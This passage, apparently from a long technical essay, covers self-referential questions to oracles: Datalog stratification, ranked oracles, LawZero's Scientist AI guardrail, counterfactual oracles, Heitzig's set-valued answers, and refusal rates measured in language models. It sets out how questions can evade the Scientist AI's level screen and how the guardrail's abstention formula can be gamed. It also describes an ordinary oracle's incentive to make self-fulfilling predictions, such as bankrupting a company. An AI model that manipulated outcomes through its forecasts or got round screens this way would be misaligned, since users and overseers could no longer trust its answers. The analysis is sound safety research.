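If a finite set of machines query the oracle only about each other, and each can make only a limited number of queries, a program can compute suitable odds for every reply. Fallenstein and colleagues do this by turning the questions into a game and finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game for X and its single question has three players. The first represents the oracle's reply, the second copies the first player's odds, and the third plays a guessing game against the second that keeps the copy accurate. In equilibrium, the first player chooses 1 with probability 1/2.

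No program can do this for all machines, even if it can flip coins. Suppose that one could, and that it always finished with probability 1. We could then write a machine Y that does the following:

1. It obtains its own text.
2. It works out, to within 0.1, how likely the program is to reply 1 to the question about Y at the threshold one half. It can do this by following the possible sequences of coin flips until the finished runs account for more than 90% of the probability.
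3. It outputs 0 if the estimate is above one half, and 1 otherwise.

Y is deterministic, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, never exactly one half. If Y outputs 0, the program must always reply 0, but Y's estimate shows that the program replies 1 at least 40% of the time. If Y outputs 1, the program must always reply 1, but the estimate shows that the program replies 1 at most 60% of the time. Both cases are contradictions, so random replies protect an oracle only if no machine can calculate their probabilities.

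A program can still approximate a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to model players who have to predict one another, and shows that this construction is limit-computable. A program can produce an endless series of estimates that get arbitrarily close to the right value, but it cannot in general compute how close the current estimate is. Y's calculation requires detecting when an estimate is within 0.1, so Y cannot carry it out. Anyone using the program has the same problem, since an estimate that has stayed the same for a year may still change.

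## Screening by levels: database languages and ranked oracles

A screen can pass only questions written in a form that rules out self-reference, without working out which of the others are self-referential. It only checks grammar, so it always finishes with a pass or a refusal. As long as every reference to a reply uses the required notation, the only mistake it can make is to refuse a harmless question.

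In the usual screen, each question has a whole-number level and may mention only replies to questions with a lower level. "Is Paris in France?" mentions no replies, so it can have level 0. "Did you answer yes when I asked whether Paris is in France?" needs level 1 or higher. "Will you answer no to this question?" mentions its own reply, so it would need a level below its own, and the screen rejects it whatever level the asker gives it.

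Each question has a higher level than any question it is about, so a chain of questions cannot loop back to its start, because the first question would then need two different levels. Levels also exclude Yablo's endless list, which has no loops. The levels along the list would have to keep falling forever, but they are whole numbers and cannot go below zero.

This screen is less strict than a ban on the word "you". For example, it allows asking a language model to predict the first word of its answer to another question, because the prediction can have a higher level than the answer.

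Russell's theory of types sorts things into levels. In its simplest version, individuals have type 0, sets of individuals have type 1, sets of those sets have type 2, and so on. A set may contain only things of the type just below its own, so it is ungrammatical even to ask whether a set is a member of itself. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, similarly separates an object language from the metalanguage in which people discuss it. The word "true", as applied to sentences of the object language, belongs only to the metalanguage, so no sentence can describe itself as untrue.

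### Levels in a database

Datalog is a query language for databases. The database holds plain facts, such as which trains run between which stations, and rules define new relations from them:

```
Reach(x, y)  ← Train(x, y)
Reach(x, z)  ← Train(x, y), Reach(y, z)
Cutoff(x, y) ← Station(x), Station(y), ¬Reach(x, y)
```

The arrow means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and ¬ means "not". Under the first two rules, a traveller can reach a station if a train goes there directly or goes to another station from which the traveller can reach it. Under the third, a station is cut off from another if no series of trains connects them.

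The second rule defines Reach in terms of itself, but this is harmless because the system never has to withdraw a conclusion. It starts from the facts and adds whatever follows until there is nothing new to add. The rule "p if p" would allow p to be either true or false, much as both answers to "Will you answer yes?" are correct. Datalog settles such cases by treating whatever it cannot derive as false.

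Rules that contain "not" are riskier, because the system may draw a conclusion from the absence of a fact and then derive that fact later. The extreme case is "p if not p", Datalog's version of "Will you answer no?" If p is false, the rule makes it true, but if p is true, nothing supports it.

Apt, Blair and Walker, in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, therefore allow a rule to negate only "an already known relation". Each relation gets a level at least as high as that of every relation its rules use, and higher than that of every relation they negate. Rules are called stratified if such levels exist. Here Reach can have level 1 and Cutoff level 2, so the system finishes computing Reach before it looks for stations that are out of reach.

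The test for a set of rules draws an arrow from each relation to every relation that its rules use, and marks the arrows that involve "not". Suitable levels exist exactly when no loop contains a marked arrow. A computer can check this in time polynomial in the length of the rules, according to the textbook chapter *Negation in Datalog*. *Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* (2021) notes that most practical systems that combine Datalog with negation use this restriction.

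### A useful rule that fails the test

In a simple board game, two players take turns moving the same piece along arrows between positions, and a player who cannot move loses. A single rule describes the winning positions:

```
Win(x) ← Move(x, y), ¬Win(y)
```

A position is winning for the player about to move if some move leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent. This rule defines Win in terms of "not Win", so Win would need a higher level than itself, and the test rejects the rule.

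Suppose the board has three positions, and the possible moves are from a to b, from b to a, and from b to c. Every position then has a definite value, which we can find by working backwards:

- c is losing, because it has no moves.
- b is winning, because the player can move to c.
- a is losing, because its only move leads to b, where the opponent wins.

The moves between a and b form a loop, but the exit to c settles the value of both.

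If we remove the move from b to c, the players go back and forth between a and b forever, and the game is a draw. Both positions should then be "not winning", but the rule forbids this, because a would have a move to a position that is not winning, which would make a winning. The rule does allow one position to be winning and the other not, but the board is symmetrical, so there is no reason to choose one over the other. On a loop of three positions with no exit, no assignment of "winning" and "not winning" obeys the rule.

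The test checks the rules but not the facts, so it rejects the rule for every board, even in games that always end. In one such game, players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and a player who faces an empty pile loses. Piles of 0, 3, 6 and so on are losing, and all others are winning. A finer test could give each pile its own level, equal to the number of matches in it. But that test would have to use the facts, and it would still reject the three-position board, where a and b would each need a higher level than the other.

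Rewording the rule doesn't solve the problem either. One could define the positions from which a player can win in one move, then those from which every move leads to such a position, and so on, adding a new relation at a higher level each time. A fixed list of these rules can handle games up to a fixed length. But stratified rules cannot express the general query for positions from which a player can force a win, as *Games and Argumentation* (2023) explains. *Negation in Datalog* sketches a proof, for a related game, based on the fact that any stratified set of rules can apply "not" only a limited number of times, while longer games require more. In *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model*, Lifschitz considers the exclusion of the game rule a defect and argues that a really good interpretation of rules should cover it.

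### Abstaining after evaluation

A system can instead accept every rule, evaluate it against the facts, and abstain only where the result is unsettled. Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf introduced a way to do this in 1988, called the well-founded semantics. It makes each possible fact true, false or undefined. *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) describes how to compute these values by closing in on the true facts from both sides. For the game, the method keeps a list of sure wins and a list of possible wins:

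1. Start with no sure wins.
2. List as possible wins all positions with a move to a position that is not a sure win.
3. List as sure wins all positions with a move to a position that is not even a possible win.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lists stop changing.

| Stage | Board with the exit to c | Board with only a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Sure wins at the start | none | none |
| Possible wins | a, b | a, b |
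| Sure wins | b | none |
| Possible wins | b | a, b |
| Final values of Win | true for b, false for a and c | undefined for a and b |

On the board with the exit, c has no moves, so it is not a possible win. This makes b a sure win, which removes a from the possible wins. On the other board, the lists never change after the first round. The list of sure wins can only grow and the list of possible wins can only shrink, so on a finite board the process always ends. As in Kripke's theory of truth, the positions left undecided are those whose values depend only on one another.

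Positions in a loop can be undefined even when the loop has an exit. In an example from *Negation in Datalog*, positions a, b and c form a loop, and the only way out is to move from a to d. The opponent can then win by moving from d to a dead end, so a player at a does better to stay in the loop. All three positions in the loop are undefined, while the other four on the board have definite values.

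One could also use a stable model, which is an assignment of true and false that fits the rules. But *Logica-TGD* (2025) points out that a game can have none, one or several, and perhaps none that describes the game correctly. For the board with only a and b, Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* gives the two assignments mentioned above, each of which treats a draw as a win for one side. The well-founded semantics instead leaves a position undefined exactly when it is drawn.

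The well-founded semantics gives the same answers as the level-by-level method whenever the rules are stratified. It also answers every question about the pile of matches, and on the looped boards it leaves only the drawn positions undefined.

Loops of this kind can also occur in office procedures. Thapa (2026), in *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, describes a policy under which an eligible application is approved unless it is blocked. A high-risk application is blocked unless it is cleared, and an audited application is cleared unless it is blocked. If an application is eligible, high-risk and audited, the block and the clearance each depend on the absence of the other, so approval is undefined. Adding one fact can settle the matter. The application is approved if a separate clearance is on file, and fails if a violation is recorded.

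The office thus learns from an undefined answer that its policy doesn't settle the case, but not necessarily how to fix that. Thapa proves that deciding whether a given number of changes to the facts can settle an undefined answer is NP-complete, even for the board game's single rule.

Sometimes a different set of rules can avoid the abstention. On the board with only a and b, the correct answer to "Can the player at a force a win?" is no. The game rule cannot give this answer because it treats every position that is not winning as losing. According to *Negation in Datalog*, any set of rules has a counterpart that derives the same true facts and leaves nothing undefined. For the game, such rules would answer no for both drawn and losing positions.

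### Why a weak language makes this possible

The theorems about programs do not prevent Datalog from settling its queries, because Datalog cannot express the questions those theorems use. It has no arithmetic and no way to build new objects, so its rules can refer only to things the database or the rules already name. A query cannot encode a program as a number or run a copy of the system. For a board with 100 positions, the system has to settle only 100 possible facts about Win. *Games and Argumentation* notes that the system can do this in polynomial time for any finite board.

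To achieve this, the designers of the language give up a great deal of ordinary programming. Apt and colleagues explain that evaluation may never finish if the language allows function symbols, which can build endless new terms such as "the successor of the successor of x". In *Logic Programming and Negation*, Apt and Bol (1994) describe the standard interpretations of negation in such richer languages as "highly undecidable to various degrees".

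Even in Datalog, a screen that reads only the rules cannot be perfect. *Negation in Datalog* reports that no program can always determine whether a rule set will give definite answers on every possible database. Evaluating the rules on one database takes finite time, but there are infinitely many databases. The argument about finite lists of exceptions that applied to questions about programs therefore applies here too. A screen that passes only rule sets that always give definite answers must also refuse infinitely many harmless ones.

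### An oracle with ranks

Levels can also control an oracle far more powerful than a database. *EFI Pairs Without One-Way Puzzles* (Mantri, 2026) uses such an oracle to study a problem in quantum cryptography. An EFI pair is a pair of quantum states that are easy to produce and very different, but that no efficient procedure can tell apart. A one-way puzzle is easy to generate together with its solution but hard to solve. Cryptographers can construct EFI pairs from one-way puzzles, but they do not know whether the reverse is possible.

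Mantri constructs an imaginary world in which one-way puzzles do not exist, but an EFI pair remains secure against attackers with limited access to an oracle. The oracle makes the puzzles easy to solve by giving the exact probability of any output of a quantum program, one binary digit at a time. These programs may also call the oracle, which leads to a contradiction unless such calls are restricted.

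Mantri's example is a program C that asks the oracle for the first binary digit of the probability that C outputs 0. This digit is 1 if the probability is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. C then outputs the digit it receives.

- If the oracle returns 1, C always outputs 1. The probability that it outputs 0 is therefore zero, and the digit should have been 0.
- If the oracle returns 0, C always outputs 0. The probability that it outputs 0 is therefore one, and the digit should have been 1.

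A reflective oracle can deal with a similar program by flipping a coin, but Mantri's oracle has to return fixed, exact digits. Mantri suggests that approximate probabilities would also be consistent, but avoids them because the proof would have to track the errors. Approximation alone would not remove the contradiction, though, because the estimates would also have to be random. Suppose the oracle always gives the same estimate for the same question, accurate to within 0.1, and C outputs 1 if the estimate is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An estimate of at least 0.5 makes the true probability that C outputs 1 zero, and a lower estimate makes it one, so the estimate is off by at least 0.5 in either case.

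Mantri solves this by giving each query a rank. A query of rank r may only be about programs whose own queries have ranks below r. Rank-0 queries are about programs that never query the oracle for a probability, so their answers are fixed. Those answers determine the behavior of programs that make only rank-0 queries. This fixes the answers at rank 1, and so on for each higher rank, so exactly one oracle fits the definition.

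The oracle also has to recognise queries that break the rule. This is difficult if a program chooses the ranks of its queries while it is running, so Mantri applies the rule to the program's text instead of its behaviour. Every call to the oracle must state either its rank or an upper limit on its rank. If a call exceeds its limit when the program runs, it returns 0. The oracle can therefore check a query by reading the code alone.

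Suppose the call inside C has rank 5. The call is about C, which contains a call of rank 5, so it breaks the rule and the oracle returns 0. C then outputs 0. A separate query of rank 6 may be about C, and the oracle correctly returns 1. This resembles the question "Will you answer no?", which a bystander can answer even though the system cannot.

The 0 that C receives looks like an ordinary digit, but it is wrong if read as one. Mantri's proof still works because it only needs the oracle to have a consistent definition. A question-answering system would have to mark such a reply as an abstention, or users would mistake it for an answer.

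The ranks restrict Mantri very little, because every program in the construction has a time limit. The time limit also bounds the ranks a program can write, so one can always ask about the program at a rank higher than any it can write.

### What levels cost

Screening by levels is more restrictive for people who ask ordinary questions, because it excludes every question about its own reply, including answerable ones such as "Will your answer be in English?" and "Will you abstain on this question?"

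Levels also fail when two speakers each make a claim about everything the other says, as Dean and Nixon do in Kripke's example. Each man's claim needs a higher level than everything the other says about Watergate, including the other's claim, so no assignment of levels works, even if other facts settle which of them is right. Dean could limit his claim to Nixon's statements up to level 3, but it would then no longer cover everything Nixon says.

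The guarantee also covers only references written in the approved notation. Gödel's sentence followed Russell's type rules because it referred to itself through numbers. Similarly, the program R contained a copy of the question-answering system instead of a marked call to it, so checking the levels in its text would find nothing wrong. Mantri's oracle does not have this problem because its answers depend on an infinite supply of random data, which no program's text can contain. A real question-answering system is a program, so a question can contain a copy of it unless the question language is as restricted as Datalog or the copy is too long.

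Even Datalog's restrictions do not cover what happens outside the database. Suppose a rule recommends buying every share that is not on a list of expensive ones. The rule is stratified, since it negates only a stored list. But if traders follow the recommendation, prices rise and a clerk adds the shares to the list, so the query no longer recommends them. The traders then sell, prices fall, and the clerk takes the shares off the list. The query's answer depends on its earlier answers through the traders and the clerk, who do not appear in the rules.

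## The Scientist AI design: withheld predictions and answers given as ranges

Datalog's rules leave out the traders who react to an answer, but a system that models the world can include both those traders and its own answers. LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building such a system, called the Scientist AI. It can still answer a question when its answer would affect the outcome. It predicts what would happen after each answer it could give, and looks for one that would still be right after people had read it.

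Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a predictor and a scaffold. The predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor estimates a 0.05 probability that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The scaffold is the code around the predictor, and it controls what the system releases.

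The division is meant to remove any incentive for the predictor to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Training compares its estimates with a fixed dataset and never rewards it for what happens after a prediction is released. Only the scaffold may take consequences into account, under rules that people can inspect. This is still a plan, and Bengio and colleagues describe only the requirements for such a system.

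### A language built in levels

The system needs a language for statements about its own released answers. This threatens to be circular, because every statement gives rise to a question, and the answer to that question is something new to make statements about. Bengio and colleagues avoid the circle by building the language in stages:

1. Start with a stock of basic statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, such as the one about rain in Montreal.
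2. Combine the statements built so far using "not" and "and".
3. For every pair of statements x and y built so far, add new statements about the probability that the system releases for y given x. There is one for each binary digit of that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 without end.

The first binary digit of a probability shows whether it is at least one half, so after one round the language can express "The released probability of rain in Montreal is at least one half." After another round, it can express a claim about the probability released for that statement.

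Like the ranks in the previous section, these stages exclude direct self-reference. The question "Will the probability you give in reply to this question be below one half?" would need a statement about the probability released for that same statement, and no stage adds such a statement.

Bengio and colleagues don't discuss whether a question can get around these levels, but their definition seems to allow it. The basic statements can be in ordinary language, and the definition doesn't exclude ones that describe the system's output in other words. For example, "The next number on the monitor in room 14 will be below one half" describes the system's output if the monitor displays its replies. Questions written in mathematics or code could also get around the levels, though the system's limit on question length would keep out any that contain a copy of a large network.

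The levels therefore cannot reliably screen out self-referential questions. Bengio and colleagues use them only to define the language, and handle the effects of answers separately.

### Supposing that an answer has been released

The predictor has to estimate what would follow if the scaffold released a particular number, q. Bengio and colleagues write this release as do(Q̃(y | x) = q), where Q̃(y | x) is the released answer to the question about y given x. The "do" means we suppose someone sets the answer to q from outside.

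This differs from learning that the system answered q. Learning that it gave a company a 90% chance of surviving the year is evidence that the company's accounts are sound, since the system has presumably studied them. If someone sets the answer to 90% regardless of the accounts, the answer is no evidence about them, but it can still reassure lenders and so help the company survive. Adding a "do" to a question may therefore change the predictor's estimates about the future but not those about the past.

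Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe training questions in this spirit in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview from March 2026. Each question asks how probable an event would be if the predictor gave the answer q, while allowing that it may give a different answer. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a released prediction affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data.

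The predictor's estimate doesn't have to match the outcome that releasing it would produce, because the scaffold hasn't released it yet. The circularity returns only when the scaffold chooses a number to release.

### One consistent answer, several or none

Bengio and colleagues require a released number q to satisfy this condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q is the predictor. The right side is its estimate for y on the assumption that the scaffold releases q. The condition means that the predictor would still give the number q after taking the effect of releasing it into account. The number of solutions varies:

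| Question | Estimate if the scaffold releases q | Consistent values of q | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030? | 0.05 for every q | 0.05 | releases 0.05 |
| Will the charity reach its target? (a hopeful forecast attracts donors) | 0.3 + 0.4q | 0.5 | releases 0.5 |
| Will the startup succeed? (investors read the answer) | depends on q | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | chooses one by stated criteria |
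| Will there be many Covid-19 cases? (officials order distancing if q is above 0.5) | 1 if q is at most 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | looks for the q closest to its own estimate |

In each case, the scaffold can still withhold the number if releasing it looks too harmful.

When several values are consistent, Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose by criteria that people can read and audit. It may, for example, prefer the value with the lowest predicted probability of some harm. This moves the choice out of the neural network and into rules that its makers have to write down, though the choice itself still has influence.

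A question can have no consistent value only if people's reactions jump suddenly as q changes. If the estimate changes smoothly with q, its graph must cross the line where the two are equal. In the Covid-19 example, the estimate jumps from 1 to 0 just above one half, so its graph never meets that line. Heitzig recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used an argument of this type in 1954 to show that correct public predictions can exist.

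The scaffold can then release the number that comes closest to satisfying the condition. If we measure closeness by the difference between q and the resulting estimate, the best choice is 0.5. With that forecast, the officials do not act, many people fall ill, and the error is 0.5. Releasing 0.51 would lead the officials to order distancing, and there would be few cases, but the error would be 0.51. Both numbers are poor forecasts, yet whether there is an outbreak depends on a 0.01 difference in their errors. The scaffold could give weight to predicted harm and release 0.51, but it would then be choosing the number for its effect on the officials.

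"Will you answer no to this question?" is in the same position if someone disguises it as a basic statement about a monitor. Any number the scaffold releases will be wrong by at least one half. Unlike a reflective oracle, which answers such questions at random, the scaffold releases a fixed number that looks like any other forecast. Users could tell that something was wrong only if the scaffold also reported the size of the mismatch, or if its makers set it to abstain when the mismatch was large.

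### Withholding a prediction

The predictor always produces a number, and the scaffold either releases a number or abstains by returning "noprediction". Bengio and colleagues record which of these happened in an extra, zeroth binary digit of the released answer. The language includes statements about the digits of released answers, so it also includes statements about whether the system abstains. For example, someone can ask whether the system will withhold its prediction about rain in Montreal, and the scaffold can answer that question or abstain on it too.

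The question "Will you abstain on this question?" is not in the language, but someone could again ask it by describing the system's output in other words. The consistency condition then leads the system to the right answer, no, which it gives as a probability as close to 0 as its precision allows.

If the scaffold abstains anyway, the predictor can still infer that the correct answer is now yes, but the scaffold can give that answer only in reply to a later question.

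The usual reason for withholding a prediction is harm. The designers describe a harmful event H, and a part of the system called the guardrail calculates how much more likely H becomes if the scaffold releases the prediction than if it abstains:

Δ = [logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = noprediction))]₊

Here c is the context, logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and the small plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. The scaffold withholds the prediction if Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers choose.

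In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, and a 30% chance of harm if the user learns that estimate. LawZero doesn't give the risk of harm if the predictor abstains. If that risk is 1%, Δ is about 3.7, and a scaffold with a threshold of 1 returns "noprediction". If it is 29%, Δ is only about 0.05, and the scaffold releases the prediction. The formula measures how much an answer adds to the risk of harm, so the scaffold doesn't withhold an answer just because the situation is already dangerous.

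Both estimates can be right whatever the scaffold then does, as with the separate forecasts for an epidemic with and without social distancing. If a user will do harm only if the system answers, the guardrail can therefore correctly estimate that harm would follow an answer, and abstain without contradicting itself.

Bengio and colleagues state that the formula assumes withholding a prediction is the conservative option, because little happens afterward. They say that choosing the threshold requires a separate analysis when withholding is risky.

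This assumption can fail for the toxin question. Suppose the user knows that the system would have released a very low probability, since learning that the steps don't work is harmless. The user then has reason to think, after an abstention, that the steps are promising. If this raises the risk after abstaining to 20%, Δ falls to about 0.5, and the scaffold releases the prediction despite the 30% risk. An abstention that reveals more makes the answer appear to add less harm. The remedy, as with the museum question, is to withhold every such prediction, whatever the estimate.

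The formula also applies to only one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues point out that many acceptable releases could add up to a large effect, and that designers must check for this separately. For instance, a user could ask about each step of a recipe in turn.

### A second copy as a filter

LawZero also proposes checking questions before the system answers them. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues think two constraints may be enough. Users could ask only about facts and not about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Another instance of the Scientist AI would filter out forbidden questions and those whose answers are likely to cause significant harm.

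This filter doesn't screen for self-reference, so it would let through a harmless question about the system's next answer. The ban on questions about agents may not cover such a question either, because LawZero intends the Scientist AI not to be an agent. Read strictly, the ban would exclude many questions whose answers affect outcomes by influencing readers, such as how investors will respond to a forecast. But the scaffold would still have to put such questions to the predictor, because it can't apply the consistency condition without knowing how readers will react.

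The second instance is not involved in questions about only the first, so it can assess some that the first cannot answer. But, as with the program R, a question can also involve both the system and its filter. If the two instances are copies of the same network, they probably also share its weaknesses, so the second may miss the same dangerous questions that the first fails to detect.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

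Another approach is to ask only about a world in which the answer has no readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper, the source of the experiment with 26 companies, calls a system that answers such questions a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an event E occurs. The answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the real value of F and scores the answer against it.
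3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The score could be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. Because the oracle gains nothing when people read its answer, its best strategy is to report E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. This value does not depend on the oracle's answer, so the question has a single right answer even when readers would have defied the forecast or made it come true.

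*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) traces how this changes the oracle's incentives. An ordinary oracle that people trust could bankrupt a company by predicting that its shares will be worthless in a week, and then receive full reward for accuracy. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this, because its reward does not depend on what happens after people read its answer.

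In the experiment with the companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained the network only on episodes in which its answer stayed hidden. Its error in those episodes fell to zero. The error remained when the answers were public, because each forecast changed the profit it predicted.

Someone also has to be able to score the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that to ask whether a medical treatment will work, we must be willing to test it even when we can't see the answer. We also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer stays hidden, because the first might account for this and predict a world in which people read the second's answer. That would bring back the influence that hiding the answer was meant to remove.

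Hiding an answer only stops it from affecting the outcome through people who read it, so it doesn't help with a question that is directly about the answer. The automatic system records every hidden answer, so someone could ask, "Will the number the automatic system records for this question be below one half?" The correct answer depends on the recorded number even if nobody reads it.

### Heitzig's objection

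Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong situation, because its answer assumes that nobody will read it, and anyone who reads it knows that this is false. Suppose a startup has a 40% chance of success if its founder and investors receive no forecast. The oracle reports 40%, but in Heitzig's numerical version of the example, reading this figure lowers the chance to 31%.

How much this matters depends on why someone is asking. An official may want to know how many people will fall ill if nobody issues a warning, so that they can issue one and keep the forecast from coming true. Counterfactual answers are also accurate enough when readers have little influence over the outcome. The objection is strongest for someone like the founder, who wants to know what her chances will be after she and her investors have read the answer.

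If the oracle answers her actual question, there are again three consistent values. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold choose one, but Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead.

### Answers that are sets

Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C. A single-number report is a set with one member. The empty set, ∅, stands for a refusal, so f(∅) is the probability of the event after a refusal. A refusal is therefore one of the possible answers and, like the others, has its own effect on the event.

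Requiring f(C) to be in C ensures that the report includes the probability that holds after it is made, but this allows too many sets. For example, {0.1} and {0.9} can both pass, and because they have no member in common, no passing set is contained in all the others. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also passes for every question.

The requirement also ignores what readers may do with the answer. Someone who receives several probabilities can decide to believe only some of them and act accordingly. Heitzig therefore requires the report to contain exactly the results of all such readings:

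C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

In words, for each subset C′ of the report C, including the empty set and C itself, the event has some probability if readers treat C′ as the answer. C must contain exactly these probabilities.

At least one set always meets this requirement, and one such set is contained in all the others. This follows from a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, because a larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one and so never leads to fewer results. Heitzig's oracle reports this smallest set. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the report always includes f(∅), which is what would have happened if the oracle had refused to answer. The report is therefore never empty, so the oracle never refuses.

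If the answer doesn't affect the event, the smallest set contains only the ordinary forecast. Otherwise, the oracle can build the set in stages, much as Kripke's theory assigns truth values. It starts with the empty set, works out the result of every subset, collects these results into a new set, and repeats.

### The startup example

Heitzig gives the startup a specific formula. For a single number p, the chance of success after the announcement is g(p), a smooth curve that equals p at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Announcing a number below 0.8 but above 0.1 leads to a lower chance than announced, while a number between 0.8 and 0.9 leads to a slightly higher one. This is why 0.8 is precarious. For a set with midpoint m and width w,

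f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

A wider set unsettles the founder more and moves her chances closer to the baseline of 0.4. If the system refuses to answer, her chances are exactly 0.4.

The first stage gives {0.40}, the result of a refusal. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, so the second stage gives {0.31, 0.40}. This set has four subsets:

| Subset that readers adopt | Chance of success that follows |
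|---|---|
| ∅ (a refusal) | 0.40 |
| {0.40} | 0.31 |
| {0.31} | 0.23 |
| {0.31, 0.40} | 0.27 |

The third stage therefore gives {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40}. This set has 16 subsets, so the fourth stage can have up to 16 values and the fifth up to 65,536. The values move down towards 0.1 but never rise above 0.4, so the process never reaches 0.8 or 0.9. Using a grid of probabilities, Heitzig finds that the smallest set consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40.

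Such a set is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken ranges. The startup's range is then 0.10 to 0.40. If reactions meet some fairly mild conditions, one end of the range is always the chance after a refusal, and the other is the figure a founder would reach by repeated correction. The founder would ask for a single number, work out the chance that announcing it would lead to, announce that chance instead, and repeat until the figure stopped changing.

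The answer therefore depends largely on the effect of a refusal. If the founder had an 85% chance after a refusal, the same method would give a range of 0.85 to 0.90.

A different rule requires the report to include all three self-consistent values as well as the baseline. It gives a range of 0.10 to 0.90. Putting the possible reports into Heitzig's formula gives the following results:

| Report | Chance of success that follows |
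|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% |
| refusal | 40% |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | about 22% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | about 41% |

Each range contains the chance that results from announcing it, but the founder learns only that her chances are between 10% and 40%, or between 10% and 90%.

The oracle calculates that the narrower range leads to a chance of about 22%, but it cannot report 22%, because doing so would lower the chance to 17%. The founder's investors might do the same calculation and act as if the oracle had reported 22%. The result, 17%, would still be within the range they received, which is the advantage of taking every subset into account.

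The example also shows that the choice still affects the outcome when the oracle doesn't make it. The oracle's builder has to choose between the two rules, and the founder's chances are nearly twice as high under one as under the other. Under the rule that gives the smallest set, she would have been better off with a refusal. Heitzig aims only to keep the oracle from steering outcomes, and a rule fixed in advance does that. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

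### What a range does with an unanswerable question

A set can also answer questions that no single number can. Take the question "Will every number in your answer be below one half?" If the system refuses to answer, its response contains no numbers, so the correct answer is yes and the first stage gives {1}. If it announces 1, the correct answer is no, which adds 0 to the set. The set {0, 1} meets Heitzig's requirement because it contains a 1, which makes the correct answer no, and the corresponding probability, 0, is also in the set.

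The oracle's response contains nothing false, but it tells the user only that the answer is either no or yes. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, its response is 0 to 1, which rules out nothing and so tells the user as little about the event as an abstention would. However, anyone who sees the range can work out that the correct answer is no.

Heitzig suggests that the Scientist AI could use this method where its scaffold now chooses among several consistent values. The predictor would estimate f for each possible report, and the scaffold would search for the smallest set. The scaffold that Bengio and colleagues describe releases either one number or "noprediction", so it would first need a way to release sets. The guardrail could use ranges too. Heitzig proposes that when the estimated risk of harm is a range, the system use its upper end to choose between releasing the answer,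 abstaining and deferring the decision.

All of this depends on good estimates of f, which Heitzig's theorems assume. As with the forecasts for the three shares, nobody can check the estimates for reports that the oracle never makes.

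## What refusal costs: measurements on language models

Today's language models learn during training which questions to decline, without a scaffold that works out the effect of each possible reply. This learned screen lets through some questions it should stop and refuses others the model could have answered. The theorems show that no screen can always avoid both errors, but they don't show how often a given model makes them.

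Describing a system that can abstain requires both its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. Either figure alone is easy to improve. A system can reach full coverage by answering every question, and it may never be wrong if it answers only the easiest question in a thousand.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below follow from the first three.

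| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 54% | 76% |

For every hundred questions, o4-mini gives two more right answers than the other model and 49 more wrong ones.

A system can trade coverage for accuracy by estimating how likely its answer is to be right and abstaining when the estimate is below some threshold. Suppose it estimates 95% for 60 questions and 50% for another 40, and these estimates are accurate. With a threshold of 40%, it answers all 100 questions and gets 23 wrong. With a threshold of 75%, it answers only the first 60 and gets 3 wrong, so its error rate falls from 23% to 5%. But it also withholds 20 right answers along with 20 wrong ones. It would need better estimates to separate those two groups, because any threshold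 treats all 40 questions the same way.

GPT-4o behaves as if it had such a threshold, even when nobody gives it one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, and found that the model abstained half the time at 77% confidence and more often at lower confidence.

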